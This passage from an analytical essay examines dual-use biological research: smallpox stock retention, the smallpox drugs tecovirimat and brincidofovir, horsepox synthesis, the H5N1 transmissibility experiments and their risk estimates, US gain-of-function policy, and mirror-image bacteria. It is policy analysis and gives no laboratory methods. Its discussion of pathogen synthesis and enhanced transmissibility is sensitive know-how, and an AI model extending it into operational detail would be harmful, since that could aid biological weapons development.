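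*Why we still need smallpox*, a Deccan Herald article defending retention, accepted that the samples "should — and eventually will — be destroyed" and disputed only the timing. The American position is therefore a request for more time, so it matters what work has to be finished first.

A hidden stock of smallpox virus is a good reason to want medicines against the disease, but not by itself a reason to keep the official stocks, because scientists might be able to develop those medicines without them.

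### Which products need live virus?

In 1999 the American government asked the Institute of Medicine, the health branch of the National Academies, to assess the scientific need for live smallpox virus. The committee could not know which medicines anyone would pay for, so in *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) it asked whether the research would require live virus if someone wanted a particular product. This turned a general appeal to medicine into several separate claims about which products depended on live virus, which later experience could test.

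Instead of live variola, scientists could work with other orthopoxviruses, such as monkeypox virus and vaccinia, the mild virus in smallpox vaccine. They could also use pieces of variola DNA, or variola altered so that it cannot multiply. For each kind of research, the committee judged how far each substitute could replace the live virus.

A second Institute of Medicine committee repeated the assessment in *Live Variola Virus* (2009). WHO's own advisory committee on variola research has met every year since 1999 and has changed its conclusions more than once.

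| Product | Institute of Medicine, 1999 | Institute of Medicine, 2009 | WHO's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiviral drugs | Needed for some tests in cells and for full testing in animals | Needed for the last stages before approval | Needed (2018 majority, and 2023) |
| Vaccines made from ordinary vaccinia | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed beyond studies already approved (2018 majority) |
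| New kinds of vaccine | Needed for full testing | Needed if the vaccine leaves no sore on the skin | Not needed beyond approved studies (2018 majority); needed for safer vaccines that are easy to mass-produce (2023) |
| Diagnostic tests | Needed only until scientists had sequenced enough strains | Not needed, because DNA and proteins are enough | Divided (2018); needed for more work on bedside tests (2023) |
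| Basic research | Needed for some studies of how the virus defeats the immune system | Needed for such studies, but the studies are not essential | No general answer |

The strongest case in both reports for keeping the virus was the development of antiviral drugs, which stop a virus from multiplying or spreading in the body. Vaccination after exposure reduces the severity of smallpox only if it happens within about four days. A drug could help people who miss that window and people with weak immune systems, for whom ordinary smallpox vaccine is dangerous. The committees wanted researchers to test any such drug on variola, the smallpox virus, because a drug that stops a related virus might fail against variola, and some strains might resist it.

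The 1999 committee thought that basic research on variola, which infects only humans, could reveal a good deal about human immunity. This is the only benefit in the table that would not depend on a smallpox outbreak, but it is also the most speculative. The committee also wrote that the risks of keeping the virus "might well outweigh the benefits", although the government had not asked it to weigh the two.

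The first report also identified work that could be finished quickly. It said that scientists could immediately start sequencing strains from different parts of the world, and that this might justify a short delay but did not require keeping the virus indefinitely. Between 2020 and 2023, Vector was still planning to sequence 50 of its remaining 88 samples. The critics had good reason to complain about slow progress, since some of the work that justified a short delay in 1999 was still a reason for delay in 2023.

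WHO's committee widened its list of needs for live virus between 2018 and 2023. *根除天花* ("Smallpox eradication", 2024), a WHO report to its Executive Board, gives the committee's reasons: fewer people are immune to smallpox, more have weak immune systems, and synthetic biology has made it possible to recreate viruses. These are good reasons to want better medicines, but they don't explain why the committee now thought vaccine development needed live virus, when most of its members had thought otherwise five years earlier. The record on diagnostics is confusing. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) notes that the committee found live virus necessary for diagnostics in its 2022 report, but the recommendations it reprints from that report favour tests that don't use live virus.

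The committee now unanimously advises that the laboratories keep the virus safely and continue the research, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The aim is to prepare for smallpox and control mpox, the disease caused by the monkeypox virus.

### Two approved drugs

Nobody can run a normal trial of a smallpox drug, because there are no patients and it would be unethical to infect volunteers. The FDA has a special rule for such cases that lets a company show that the drug works in animals and, separately, that it is safe in people.

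The FDA approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, in July 2018. It blocks a protein that the virus needs to spread from cell to cell. The main evidence came from monkeys infected with monkeypox and rabbits infected with rabbitpox, and the drug improved survival in both species. It also helped monkeys infected with variola, the smallpox virus. But variola is so specialised to humans that a realistic disease is hard to produce in monkeys, so the FDA treated these results as supporting evidence. According to the National Academies, related viruses were used for the main evidence because the variola experiments had scientific and practical limits.

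Brincidofovir, which stops the virus from copying its DNA, was approved in June 2021 with even less use of the smallpox stocks. Its main studies used rabbits with rabbitpox and mice with mousepox, and researchers tested it against variola only in cells. Its label warns doctors that, in a trial for another infection, patients who took it for longer than the smallpox course died more often than patients on placebo.

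The 2009 committee predicted that no smallpox drug could get through the final stages before approval without live variola. Both companies did use variola, so the prediction was correct in a narrow sense, but the virus provided a check on the drugs rather than the main proof that they worked. This check is valuable because a government that buys millions of doses for one disease needs to know that the drug acts on the virus that causes it. The check also requires only a limited number of experiments. The FDA has since asked the CDC to test tecovirimat on a wider range of variola strains, and scientists could complete those tests and then stop.

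Supporters of retention now say more drugs are needed. In 2018 most members of WHO's committee wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, and brincidofovir does. By 2023 the committee thought brincidofovir's safety problems would limit its use. Russia had approved another drug, NIOCH-14, in October 2022, but it works in much the same way as tecovirimat. (WAM's *Russia registers new locally developed smallpox drug Neokh-14* (2026) reports an announcement of its registration in September 2026.) The committee therefore wants more drugs and says they will take time to develop. Critics can fairly object that this reasoning could justify keeping the virus for ever. The concern is still serious, because resistance to tecovirimat appeared in a small share of mpox patients who needed long treatment, mostly people with weak immune systems.

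### Tecovirimat fails in mpox

The global mpox outbreak that began in 2022 gave doctors the first chance to test tecovirimat on large numbers of sick people. Two randomised trials compared it with a placebo.

PALM007 took place in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the deadlier of the two main types of mpox virus was spreading. Congolese and NIH researchers enrolled 597 adults and children and kept them in hospital for at least two weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. Skin lesions healed in a median of seven days with tecovirimat and eight with placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five patients died in each group. The overall death rate, 1.7%, was less than half the country's usual rate for mpox, probably because everyone received good hospital care.

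The STOMP trial tested tecovirimat against the milder type of mpox in the United States and several other countries. Adults with mild or moderate disease were randomly assigned two to one to tecovirimat or placebo. By day 29, about 83% of the tecovirimat group and 84% of the placebo group had recovered. The organisers stopped recruiting in late 2024 after an interim analysis. Patients who were pregnant, had severe disease or had badly weakened immunity all received the drug, so the trial cannot show whether it helped them.

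These results do not prove that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox. Most of the patients would have recovered without the drug, and many had been ill for several days before their first dose. Antivirals usually work best when given early. Smallpox is also much deadlier than mpox, so a drug that slows the virus could save more lives. Only ten patients died in PALM007, far too few to detect even a large effect on survival.

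But the trials weaken the main evidence for the drug. The FDA had relied partly on studies of monkeys infected with monkeypox, and people infected with the same virus gained no measurable benefit. Both results can be right, because the monkeys received a dose of virus that kills most untreated animals, and the researchers measured survival rather than healing. Still, the trials give reason to be less confident in using the animal results to predict how well the drug would work against smallpox in people. Testing the drug on variola in a laboratory dish does not remove this doubt, because it shows only that the drug acts on the virus, not that a patient will recover.

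Defenders of smallpox research often argue that it has already helped against mpox. Their case is stronger for the vaccine than for the drug. Governments had bought the vaccine, MVA-BN, in case of smallpox. It cannot multiply in the human body and is safe for people with weak immunity. Health services used it widely from 2022, and observational studies suggest that two doses prevent about four in five cases of mpox.

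The stocks contributed little to MVA-BN, though, which is a weakened form of vaccinia. The 2009 committee had thought that approval of a vaccine that leaves no sore on the skin would require live variola, but the FDA licensed MVA-BN in 2019 mainly because it produced antibodies against vaccinia as well as an older vaccine did. Experiments in animals infected with related viruses provided more evidence. The agency did later ask for comparisons using variola. Governments funded the vaccine because they feared smallpox, and they would have had the same fear if both laboratories had destroyed their stocks in 1999, since their main concern was that others had hidden stocks.

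### The horsepox virus

In January 2018 the virologists Ryan Noyce and David Evans of the University of Alberta, with Seth Lederman of Tonix Pharmaceuticals, reported in a scientific journal that they had built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but it is so closely related to the smallpox virus that many experts took the work as proof that someone could build that virus too.

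The team justified the work by saying it could lead to a safer vaccine. Older smallpox vaccines based on vaccinia sometimes cause inflammation of the heart, and historical evidence suggests that some 19th-century vaccines were closer to horsepox than to modern vaccinia. Tonix hoped that a vaccine like those earlier ones would protect well with fewer side effects. Evans also thought the world needed to accept that such synthesis was possible and plan for it.

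Critics, including the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz, replied that safer vaccines already existed. Japan had licensed one called LC16 in 1975, and European regulators had approved MVA-BN in 2013. Researchers also did not need to synthesise horsepox to study it, because the CDC had a natural sample from an outbreak in Mongolia in 1976. Evans reportedly believed that the sample would not be available for a commercial product. If permission was the obstacle, the team could have tried to get it before publishing a demonstration that might help someone make smallpox.

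The critics were right that smallpox vaccines did not depend on horsepox. At the start of 2024, all the available vaccines that WHO described were still based on vaccinia. A horsepox vaccine might still turn out better than the alternatives, but its net benefit would be only the improvement over MVA-BN and LC16. The demonstration that horsepox virus could be built from synthetic DNA cannot be undone. Its defenders can say that it added little to the danger, since scientists had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and experts advising WHO had concluded in 2015 that synthetic biology was increasing the risk of smallpox. But the 2015 conclusion also counts against Evans's second reason for the work, because it shows that WHO did not need a demonstration to take the danger seriously. Similar disputes had already begun over research that made influenza viruses more dangerous in order to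 prepare for them.

### If anyone could rebuild smallpox

The possibility of synthesizing the virus weakens the case for destroying the two stocks. In the 1990s, destroying them would have removed every known source of the virus. In 2024 the National Academies concluded that destruction "would no longer eliminate the threat" because scientists can recreate the virus from published sequences. Henderson's plan to treat possession as a crime would also be harder to enforce against a team that made the virus from scratch.

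Destroying the stocks would still remove some risk, though less than it would have in 1999. Rebuilding variola takes skill, equipment and materials that a supplier may refuse to sell, while a thief or a disloyal employee at one of the two laboratories would get an intact virus. The virus could also escape from either laboratory by accident.

Synthesis also weakens the claim that the stocks are indispensable. If scientists can rebuild variola, destroying the stocks could be reversed, and a future government that urgently needed live virus to develop a drug could have it made. An outbreak would supply fresh virus too, though by then it would be too late to start developing a drug. WHO's rules forbid anyone to produce live variola from DNA, and no laboratory except the two repositories may hold more than a fifth of its genome. Rebuilding the virus for research would therefore require a rule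 change, and many countries would rightly object that it recreates the danger. Scientists would also have no original virus to compare with the rebuilt one.

Supporters of retention cannot easily argue that synthesis makes destroying the stocks pointless. If synthesizing the virus is easy enough for that, researchers could also use synthesis to replace most of what destruction would lose. If it is too difficult, the official stocks remain an important part of the danger. Supporters can reply that a hostile group needs to succeed only once and in secret, while researchers need approved strains and a legal way to get them. This is true, but the obstacle for researchers is mostly legal, and the Assembly that made the rules could change them.

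If the laboratories destroyed their stocks, nobody could rebuild a strain that had not been sequenced. Finishing the sequences would therefore reduce the scientific knowledge lost, and WHO's committee wants the two laboratories to publish them all. But publishing them would also give people the sequences they would need to make the virus. Scientists published complete sequences of two deadly strains in the early 1990s, partly so that the laboratories could destroy the virus without losing the knowledge. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* mistakenly says that nobody had sequenced the virus by 1996, and that destroying the stocks that year would therefore have prevented this risk.

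## Making flu viruses more transmissible to prepare for pandemics

The two smallpox laboratories store a natural virus, but in 2011 two teams of virologists deliberately made a deadly flu virus spread more easily. They defended the work as preparation for a pandemic.

H5N1 influenza had devastated bird populations and killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Health officials feared it might mutate and start to do so. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo each altered H5N1 so that it could travel through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a model for human flu. NIH funded both studies, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

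American officials asked an advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whether journals should publish the results. The panel first wanted the journals to remove details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Meanwhile, the leading authors and 37 colleagues had agreed to a 60-day halt, which they extended to a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Like the halt before Asilomar, this one was voluntary and covered only certain experiments.

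People usually call this work gain-of-function research, but the term is too broad. Biologists use it for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such changes are harmless. The dispute is about the few experiments that could produce a virus able to cause a pandemic.

Supporters claimed three benefits. If scientists knew which mutations let bird flu spread among mammals, they could look for those mutations in samples from farms and markets and give early warning. Manufacturers could prepare vaccines against the strains that seemed closest to causing a pandemic. And biologists would learn how flu becomes transmissible, which might be useful in ways nobody could predict.

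### Testing the experiments against safer ones

Two epidemiologists, Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and Alison Galvani of Yale, made the most systematic case against the experiments in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They started from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. Under these rules, the risk of an experiment must not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and the experiment should yield results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study".

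Under the second rule, the work can be done only if premise 2 of the argument from benefits, dependence, holds. Supporters have to show that the ferret experiments would bring enough additional benefit over safer research at the same cost to justify the extra risk. Lipsitch and Galvani called this additional benefit the marginal benefit.

The result of the test depends on which question the safer method has to answer. In 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a rule to fund such work on H5N1 only if no safer method could answer "the same scientific question". If that question is which mutations let this virus spread between ferrets, hardly anything except the risky experiment will answer it. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted reviewers to ask instead how to save lives in the next flu pandemic, and there are many other ways to make progress on that. Fogel made a similar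 choice when he asked how else Americans could have moved their wheat, rather than what else could have done everything a railroad did.

They listed nine safer lines of research, which the table condenses to seven.

| Safer approach | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Computer models of flu proteins | The physical reasons why a mutation changes a virus's behaviour |
| Comparing the genes of many human and bird viruses | Signs of adaptation to humans, in viruses known to survive in nature |
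| Testing single proteins, or viruses that cannot multiply | Fast, cheap tests of many mutations and of how they interact |
| Comparing natural viruses from birds and from infected people | A wide range of traits, without creating a new virus |
| Altering seasonal flu but keeping the surface proteins people are immune to | Whole-virus evidence about transmission, with some protection if the virus escapes |
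| Studying how the human body resists natural flu viruses | Possible targets for new drugs |
| Vaccines against all flu strains, and faster vaccine production | Protection that does not require predicting the next strain |

The last row is the most important for the argument. If a factory can quickly make a vaccine against any strain, or if one vaccine works against all of them, predicting which strain will come matters much less.

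Lipsitch and Galvani also argued that the risky experiments were worse science for this purpose. The effect of a mutation depends on the other genes in the virus (epistasis). When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put mutations from the ferret studies into a related H5N1 virus, it did not behave as predicted. A list of dangerous mutations from one or two strains may therefore be a poor guide to the thousands of strains in birds. Safer methods cost less per test, so researchers can try each mutation in many strains.

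The safer methods have limits. Transmission depends on the whole virus, and Lipsitch and Galvani accepted that a full understanding would eventually require experiments with intact viruses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research* (2024), the report of an international task force, notes that promising results from substitute systems have not always held up in the real virus, and that some viruses have no good substitute. But the task force found that scientists use live virus partly out of professional habit. Journal editors and reviewers almost always ask for experiments with live virus, even when these add nothing useful, so a researcher who chooses the safer method may have trouble publishing.

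### One accident in a thousand years or in 33 billion

Flu researchers did most of this work in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Lipsitch and Galvani took an estimate that American laboratories of this kind have two accidental infections of staff per 1,000 laboratory-years. A programme of ten laboratories running for ten years makes 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one infection is

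1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18%

Most infections would not start a pandemic, because many people with flu infect nobody else. In published models, a single infection has a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak. Multiplying the yearly infection rate by these figures gives a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 800 that any one laboratory starts an outbreak in a given year. For the whole ten-year programme, the chance is between 1% and 11%.

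In the journal *mBio* later in 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, extended the calculation to deaths. They estimated that each year of the work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, and that a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, depending mainly on how lethal the escaped virus was. Their published range of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year uses the higher probability. At the lower probability, the expected deaths are a tenth of that.

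Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015, estimating that his own laboratory would cause less than one pandemic every 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 3 million, although both sides used much the same American accident records.

They disagreed about which accidents to count. The infections behind the American rate, four in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years, all involved bacteria, and none spread to anyone else. Fouchier thought they were irrelevant to a flu laboratory, and that there had been no infections with viruses. But 2,000 laboratory-years without a viral infection would show only that such infections are uncommon. If the true rate were one per 1,000 laboratory-years, half the rate that Lipsitch used, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none in that time. Lipsitch and Galvani pointed out in *The case against 'gain-of-function'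 experiments* that accidents in other countries, including China, had involved viruses, and that those infections had spread. Fouchier said that those laboratories had not kept to the necessary standards. But they had all been certified at biosafety level 3 or 4, so certification does not guarantee that a laboratory keeps to the standards.

Fouchier's estimate also assumed that his laboratory's extra precautions greatly reduced the risk. His staff wore respirators, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and would have received antiviral drugs and gone into isolation after an accident. These precautions surely reduce the risk, but he multiplied the reductions together, which is correct only if each precaution fails independently of the others. A worker who does not notice an exposure, or hides it, will neither take the drugs nor go into isolation. His estimate covered only one well-run laboratory,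 but publishing the results makes it easier for less careful laboratories to repeat the work.

The higher estimates have some historical support. Research may have caused a flu outbreak in 1977, though Fouchier had said that scientific research had never triggered a virus pandemic. The H1N1 strain that appeared that year was almost identical to one from the 1950s, which suggests it had been kept frozen in between. Kawaoka himself had co-written an article describing the evidence. Lipsitch and Galvani considered a laboratory accident the most likely explanation. Other scholars have since argued that a failed vaccine trial is more likely, which would still mean that medical research caused the outbreak.

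Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is too wide to show whether the experiments' benefits outweigh their risks. Suppose a natural flu pandemic kills 10 million people once every 40 years, or 250,000 a year on average. If the experiments reduced that toll by one part in a thousand, they would save 250 lives a year. That is slightly more than the 200 expected deaths at the bottom of the range for one laboratory, but the 1.4 million at the top is thousands of times higher. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that assessed the risks and benefits for the American government in 2016, decided that the data on human error in laboratories were too poor to estimate the absolute risk reliably. It concentrated instead on how much riskier the altered viruses were than natural ones.

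The alternatives test therefore matters more than the accident figures. If safer research would save as many lives for the same money, the risky experiments have no net benefit, and even a 1 in 33 billion risk is not worth taking. If the experiments have a large benefit that nothing else can provide, the decision depends on the size of the risk, which nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand.

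### Fouchier and Kawaoka on the benefits

Fouchier and Kawaoka objected that the proposed alternatives would not answer the same question as their experiments. They said studies in ferrets were necessary to understand how flu spreads among mammals. Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that the safer methods might not answer exactly the same question, but replied that understanding transmission is not an end in itself when the research puts lives at risk. They added that Fouchier and Kawaoka had not compared their work with other ways to reduce deaths from flu.

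On vaccines, Kawaoka said the ferret results could help people judge which H5N1 viruses in circulation had more potential to cause a pandemic. His example was a mutation that helps bird flu grow in mammalian cells, which he said gain-of-function experiments with H5N1 had identified. This was a poor example because researchers had proposed the mutation as a general danger sign before the ferret studies, and others had already found that it did not make the 2009 pandemic strain more virulent or transmissible. In 2010, Fouchier's own laboratory published one of the papers that showed this.

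Kawaoka's other argument was better. Some prominent virologists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread among mammals, and the ferret studies showed that it could. Stockpiled vaccines expire, so governments must repeatedly decide whether to replace them, and Kawaoka thought they should base that decision on evidence. Lipsitch and Galvani answered that the United States had stockpiled tens of millions of doses of H5N1 vaccine despite the doubts. They added that transmission between ferrets does not prove transmission between people. The studies may still have made officials more willing to renew the stockpile, but Kawaoka did not name a government that would otherwise have let it expire.

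He repeated the argument in June 2014, after his team had built a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. He said the study "strongly supports stockpiling antiviral drugs" and asked what counted as a life-saving benefit if this did not. Governments that could afford the drugs already had good reason to stockpile them. The study gave them another reason, which has some value, but much less than the stockpile itself.

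Scientists for Science, a group that included both Fouchier and Kawaoka, offered a broader defence. Its 2014 statement said that research often has unexpected results, which makes its risks and benefits hard to assess. The history of recombinant DNA illustrates this well. But safer experiments also have unexpected results, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out in its report. The Bulletin concluded that unknowable benefits are a reason to do science in general, but not to prefer risky research.

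### Did the experiments change any decision?

Gryphon's assessment found unique benefits in some kinds of gain-of-function research, but mostly in work that few people wanted to stop. Vaccine manufacturers need flu strains that grow well in eggs or cells, and they get them by altering the virus. Researchers adapt coronaviruses to mice so that they can test drugs and vaccines on sick animals. Gryphon found that experiments that make animal flu more transmissible might help identify the animal viruses most worth making vaccines against in advance, and that safer methods could not fully replace this benefit. How much the experiments help depends on how well countries monitor their animals and on whether a mutation has the same effect in different strains.

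Vaccine production depends on gain-of-function research in the broad sense, but not on making H5N1 spread through the air. Defenders of the ferret experiments therefore cannot justify them by citing the benefits of gain-of-function research as a whole.

The supporters' best example is the choice of strains for vaccines. In 2014, specialists from laboratories that advise WHO described how gain-of-function findings had helped them select candidate vaccine viruses, the starting material that manufacturers would need in a pandemic. One case was a set of H5N1 viruses from Cambodia in 2013, which carried mutations that experiments had linked to infection of mammals. The research informed a real decision, but it is harder to say what difference it made. The Cambodian viruses were already infecting and killing people, which is a strong reason to prepare a vaccine whatever mutations they carry, and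 the specialists also considered how far the viruses had drifted from older vaccine strains. They drew on several kinds of experiment, so the contested ones deserve only part of the credit.

Surveillance laboratories have also made some use of the findings. They check H5N1 from infected animals and people, including the strain that reached American dairy cattle in 2024, against lists of worrying mutations to which the ferret studies contributed. *An aggregated dataset of serial morbidity and titer measurements* reports that American and WHO risk assessments consider ferret data. But most of those data come from infecting ferrets with natural viruses, which Lipsitch and Galvani did not oppose. The *Bulletin* task force also noted that earlier, safer research had already found many of the mutations that the H5N1 experiments identified as important.

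An early warning saves lives only if people receive it in time and act on it. Between 2008 and 2013, most H5N1 sequences from birds were more than eight months old by the time they reached a major public database. By 2014 scientists knew that the natural form of another bird flu, H7N9, infected people, bound well to human cells and could spread through the air between ferrets. Most live bird markets in China stayed open, even though this was much stronger evidence of danger than a resemblance to a laboratory strain.

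The critics' best example came later, from COVID-19. In January 2020 researchers designed the first vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and several were in use by the end of the year. Nobody had needed to predict the strain or build it beforehand, so this supports Lipsitch and Galvani's preference for faster vaccine production. It does not show that all gain-of-function research was unnecessary, because scientists had used mouse-adapted coronaviruses before the pandemic to test treatments, including the antiviral remdesivir. In *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2020) thought the pandemic had supported some arguments of both camps. It made both preparation and avoiding accidents look more valuable.

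No licensed vaccine or drug clearly came from the ferret experiments. Their known benefits were in informing decisions that officials would probably have made anyway. This is weak evidence for a net benefit, but it doesn't prove there was none. A list of mutations might one day give a few weeks' warning of a pandemic, which could save a very large number of people.

### Bystanders cannot consent

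The first rule of the Nuremberg Code, which Lipsitch and Galvani did not use, is that everyone who takes part in an experiment must consent. If people who might catch an escaped virus counted as participants, no experiment with any pandemic risk could satisfy the Code, however useful it was. *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research* (Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson, 2015) therefore takes only the requirements of necessity and proportion from the Code and applies them to research that endangers the public without using human subjects. This adaptation is sensible, but it leaves open who may accept a risk on behalf of strangers.

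Governments often expose people to risks without asking each of them, for example when they approve an airport or a chemical plant. The people who live nearby can at least vote, sue or protest. The Cambridge residents who reviewed gene splicing in 1976 were deciding for their own city. But a flu virus that escaped in Rotterdam or Wisconsin could kill people in Jakarta or Lagos, who have no say over Dutch or American laboratories.

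Defenders can reply that nobody consents to natural pandemics either, and that if the research makes a deadly pandemic less likely or less deadly overall, everyone is safer and a reasonable person would agree to it. This reply relies on the same disputed evidence about benefits. It also assumes that the benefits reach the people who bear the risk. In 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, stopped sharing its virus samples with WHO because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. For people who would get a vaccine last, the added risk from an accident may well exceed the benefit, even if the research saves lives on average.

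The task force wanted people other than researchers and their institutions to help weigh the harms and benefits. Those who gain publications and grants would then not be the only judges, though this would not amount to consent.

### What American rules have required

In 2013, an HHS rule introduced the requirement that there be no safer alternative, and the United States kept that requirement, in various forms, for most of the next 13 years.

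| Rule | Must applicants show that no safer method would do? |
|---|---|
| HHS framework for H5N1, February 2013 | Yes, for the same scientific question |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | No. The pause stopped funding unless the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security |
| White House guidance and HHS framework, 2017 | Yes, but only "equally efficacious" alternatives counted |
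| Government-wide policy, May 2024 | Yes, in almost the same words |
| Executive order, May 2025 | No. The order suspended federal funding |
| Government-wide policy, July 2026 | No. The policy prohibits federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research |

The 2014 funding pause followed a series of accidents in government laboratories, including one that contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. The pause covered experiments expected to make influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It lasted until December 2017, when HHS adopted its new framework for reviewing such projects.

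The 2017 rules made the test easier to pass by requiring that an alternative be "equally efficacious", so a much safer experiment that gave nine-tenths of the answer did not count. They also still compared an experiment only with other methods of addressing the same question, so reviewers did not have to consider whether the money would save more lives if spent on vaccine production. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticised the rules for overlooking different experiments that would serve the same ends.

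The HHS framework also described its requirements as criteria that reviewers would "consider", which, Epstein points out, seemed to let them trade one off against another. In seven years HHS reviewed only four projects. It approved two in altered form after the pause, and *Science* reported that these came from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. It funded the third without its most dangerous parts and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some may have misunderstood the definition, but it is also possible that most relevant work never reached the reviewers.

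Confusion over definitions led to a public dispute after COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan, where a virology institute had altered bat coronaviruses with some American funding. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had paid for gain-of-function research there, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required review under the 2017 rules. The origin of the pandemic remains unproven.

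The May 2024 policy made the alternatives test clearly mandatory and removed earlier exemptions for vaccine and surveillance research. It also dropped the requirement that the new pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, which Epstein considers the most important requirement. Without it, scientists could propose to study a threat that would never exist unless they created it.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year later. It bars federal money for work that seeks or is substantially likely to produce any of seven outcomes, if the work could seriously harm society. Greater transmissibility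 and a change in the species a pathogen infects are both on the list, so experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's could no longer receive American funding. A new independent board will examine borderline projects to make sure they do not fall under the ban. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance, which is due by January 2027, and set up the reviews.

The new policy keeps a weaker form of the argument from benefits. It does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and a footnote directs reviewers to weigh help with vaccines and drugs against the possible harm. But applicants no longer have to show that a safer method would fail. This makes little difference to the ferret experiments, which are now ineligible anyway. It matters more for other dangerous research, because the requirement would have identified which projects had no safer substitute.

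The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the policy defines the forbidden research so broadly that it will weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, who would rather have the government invest in safer facilities and training. Better facilities would reduce accidents but would not stop someone from misusing a published result. The complaint about breadth is more persuasive. One of Lipsitch and Galvani's safer approaches was to alter seasonal flu and test how it spreads between animals. That work might now need the new board's approval or lose federal funding altogether, depending on how the board interprets "significant negative societal consequences".

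The policy also leaves a large gap because it does not ban privately funded experiments. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report such work, while others are only encouraged to set up similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all of this research in the United States would require new legislation.

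## Mirror-image bacteria and mirror-image drugs

The argument over mirror-image bacteria started before anyone could make one, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had already made their flu viruses when the dispute about them began. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries, some of whom had once hoped to make a mirror-image bacterium, asked their own field not to create one. Closely related research, however, may yield useful drugs.

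### Why mirror-image drugs last longer

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Chemists call this handedness chirality, and Louis Pasteur demonstrated it in 1848. Living things use almost entirely one form of each molecule. They build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA from right-handed units. Nobody knows why life uses these forms rather than their mirror images.

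Handedness matters in medicine because molecules in the body work by fitting together. An enzyme that breaks down ordinary proteins has the wrong shape for a protein made of right-handed amino acids, so it leaves that protein largely intact. Similarly, people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot metabolise it, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out.

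A mirror-image drug can therefore stay in the body longer than an ordinary one. It is also less likely to provoke an immune reaction, because immune cells have trouble cutting up a mirror protein. These cells normally cut a foreign protein into pieces and display the pieces to other cells, which then help produce antibodies. Octreotide, which doctors have used since the 1980s against some hormone-producing tumours, contains two mirror-image amino acids. Partly because of them, it lasts much longer in the blood than the natural hormone it imitates. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes more ambitious drugs called Spiegelmers, mirror-image molecules that bind to and neutralise a growth factor in cancer.

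### Why a mirror-image bacterium could be dangerous

Unlike a mirror-image drug, which a patient takes in a fixed dose, a mirror bacterium could multiply. Every molecule in it that has a handedness would be reversed, and the same properties that make mirror-image drugs useful would protect the bacterium.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the warning that the 38 researchers published in *Science*, explained how mirror bacteria might cause disease. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and through the linings of the gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If it largely failed to detect or destroy mirror bacteria, they could keep growing until they killed their host, even without the special adaptations that ordinary germs need. This might happen in many animals and plants as well as in people.

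James Smith works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the authors help to run. At a workshop in September 2025, he compared the danger from mirror bacteria to inherited immune disorders. People who lack just one important immune pathway often die young, and mirror bacteria might get past several such pathways. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussion.

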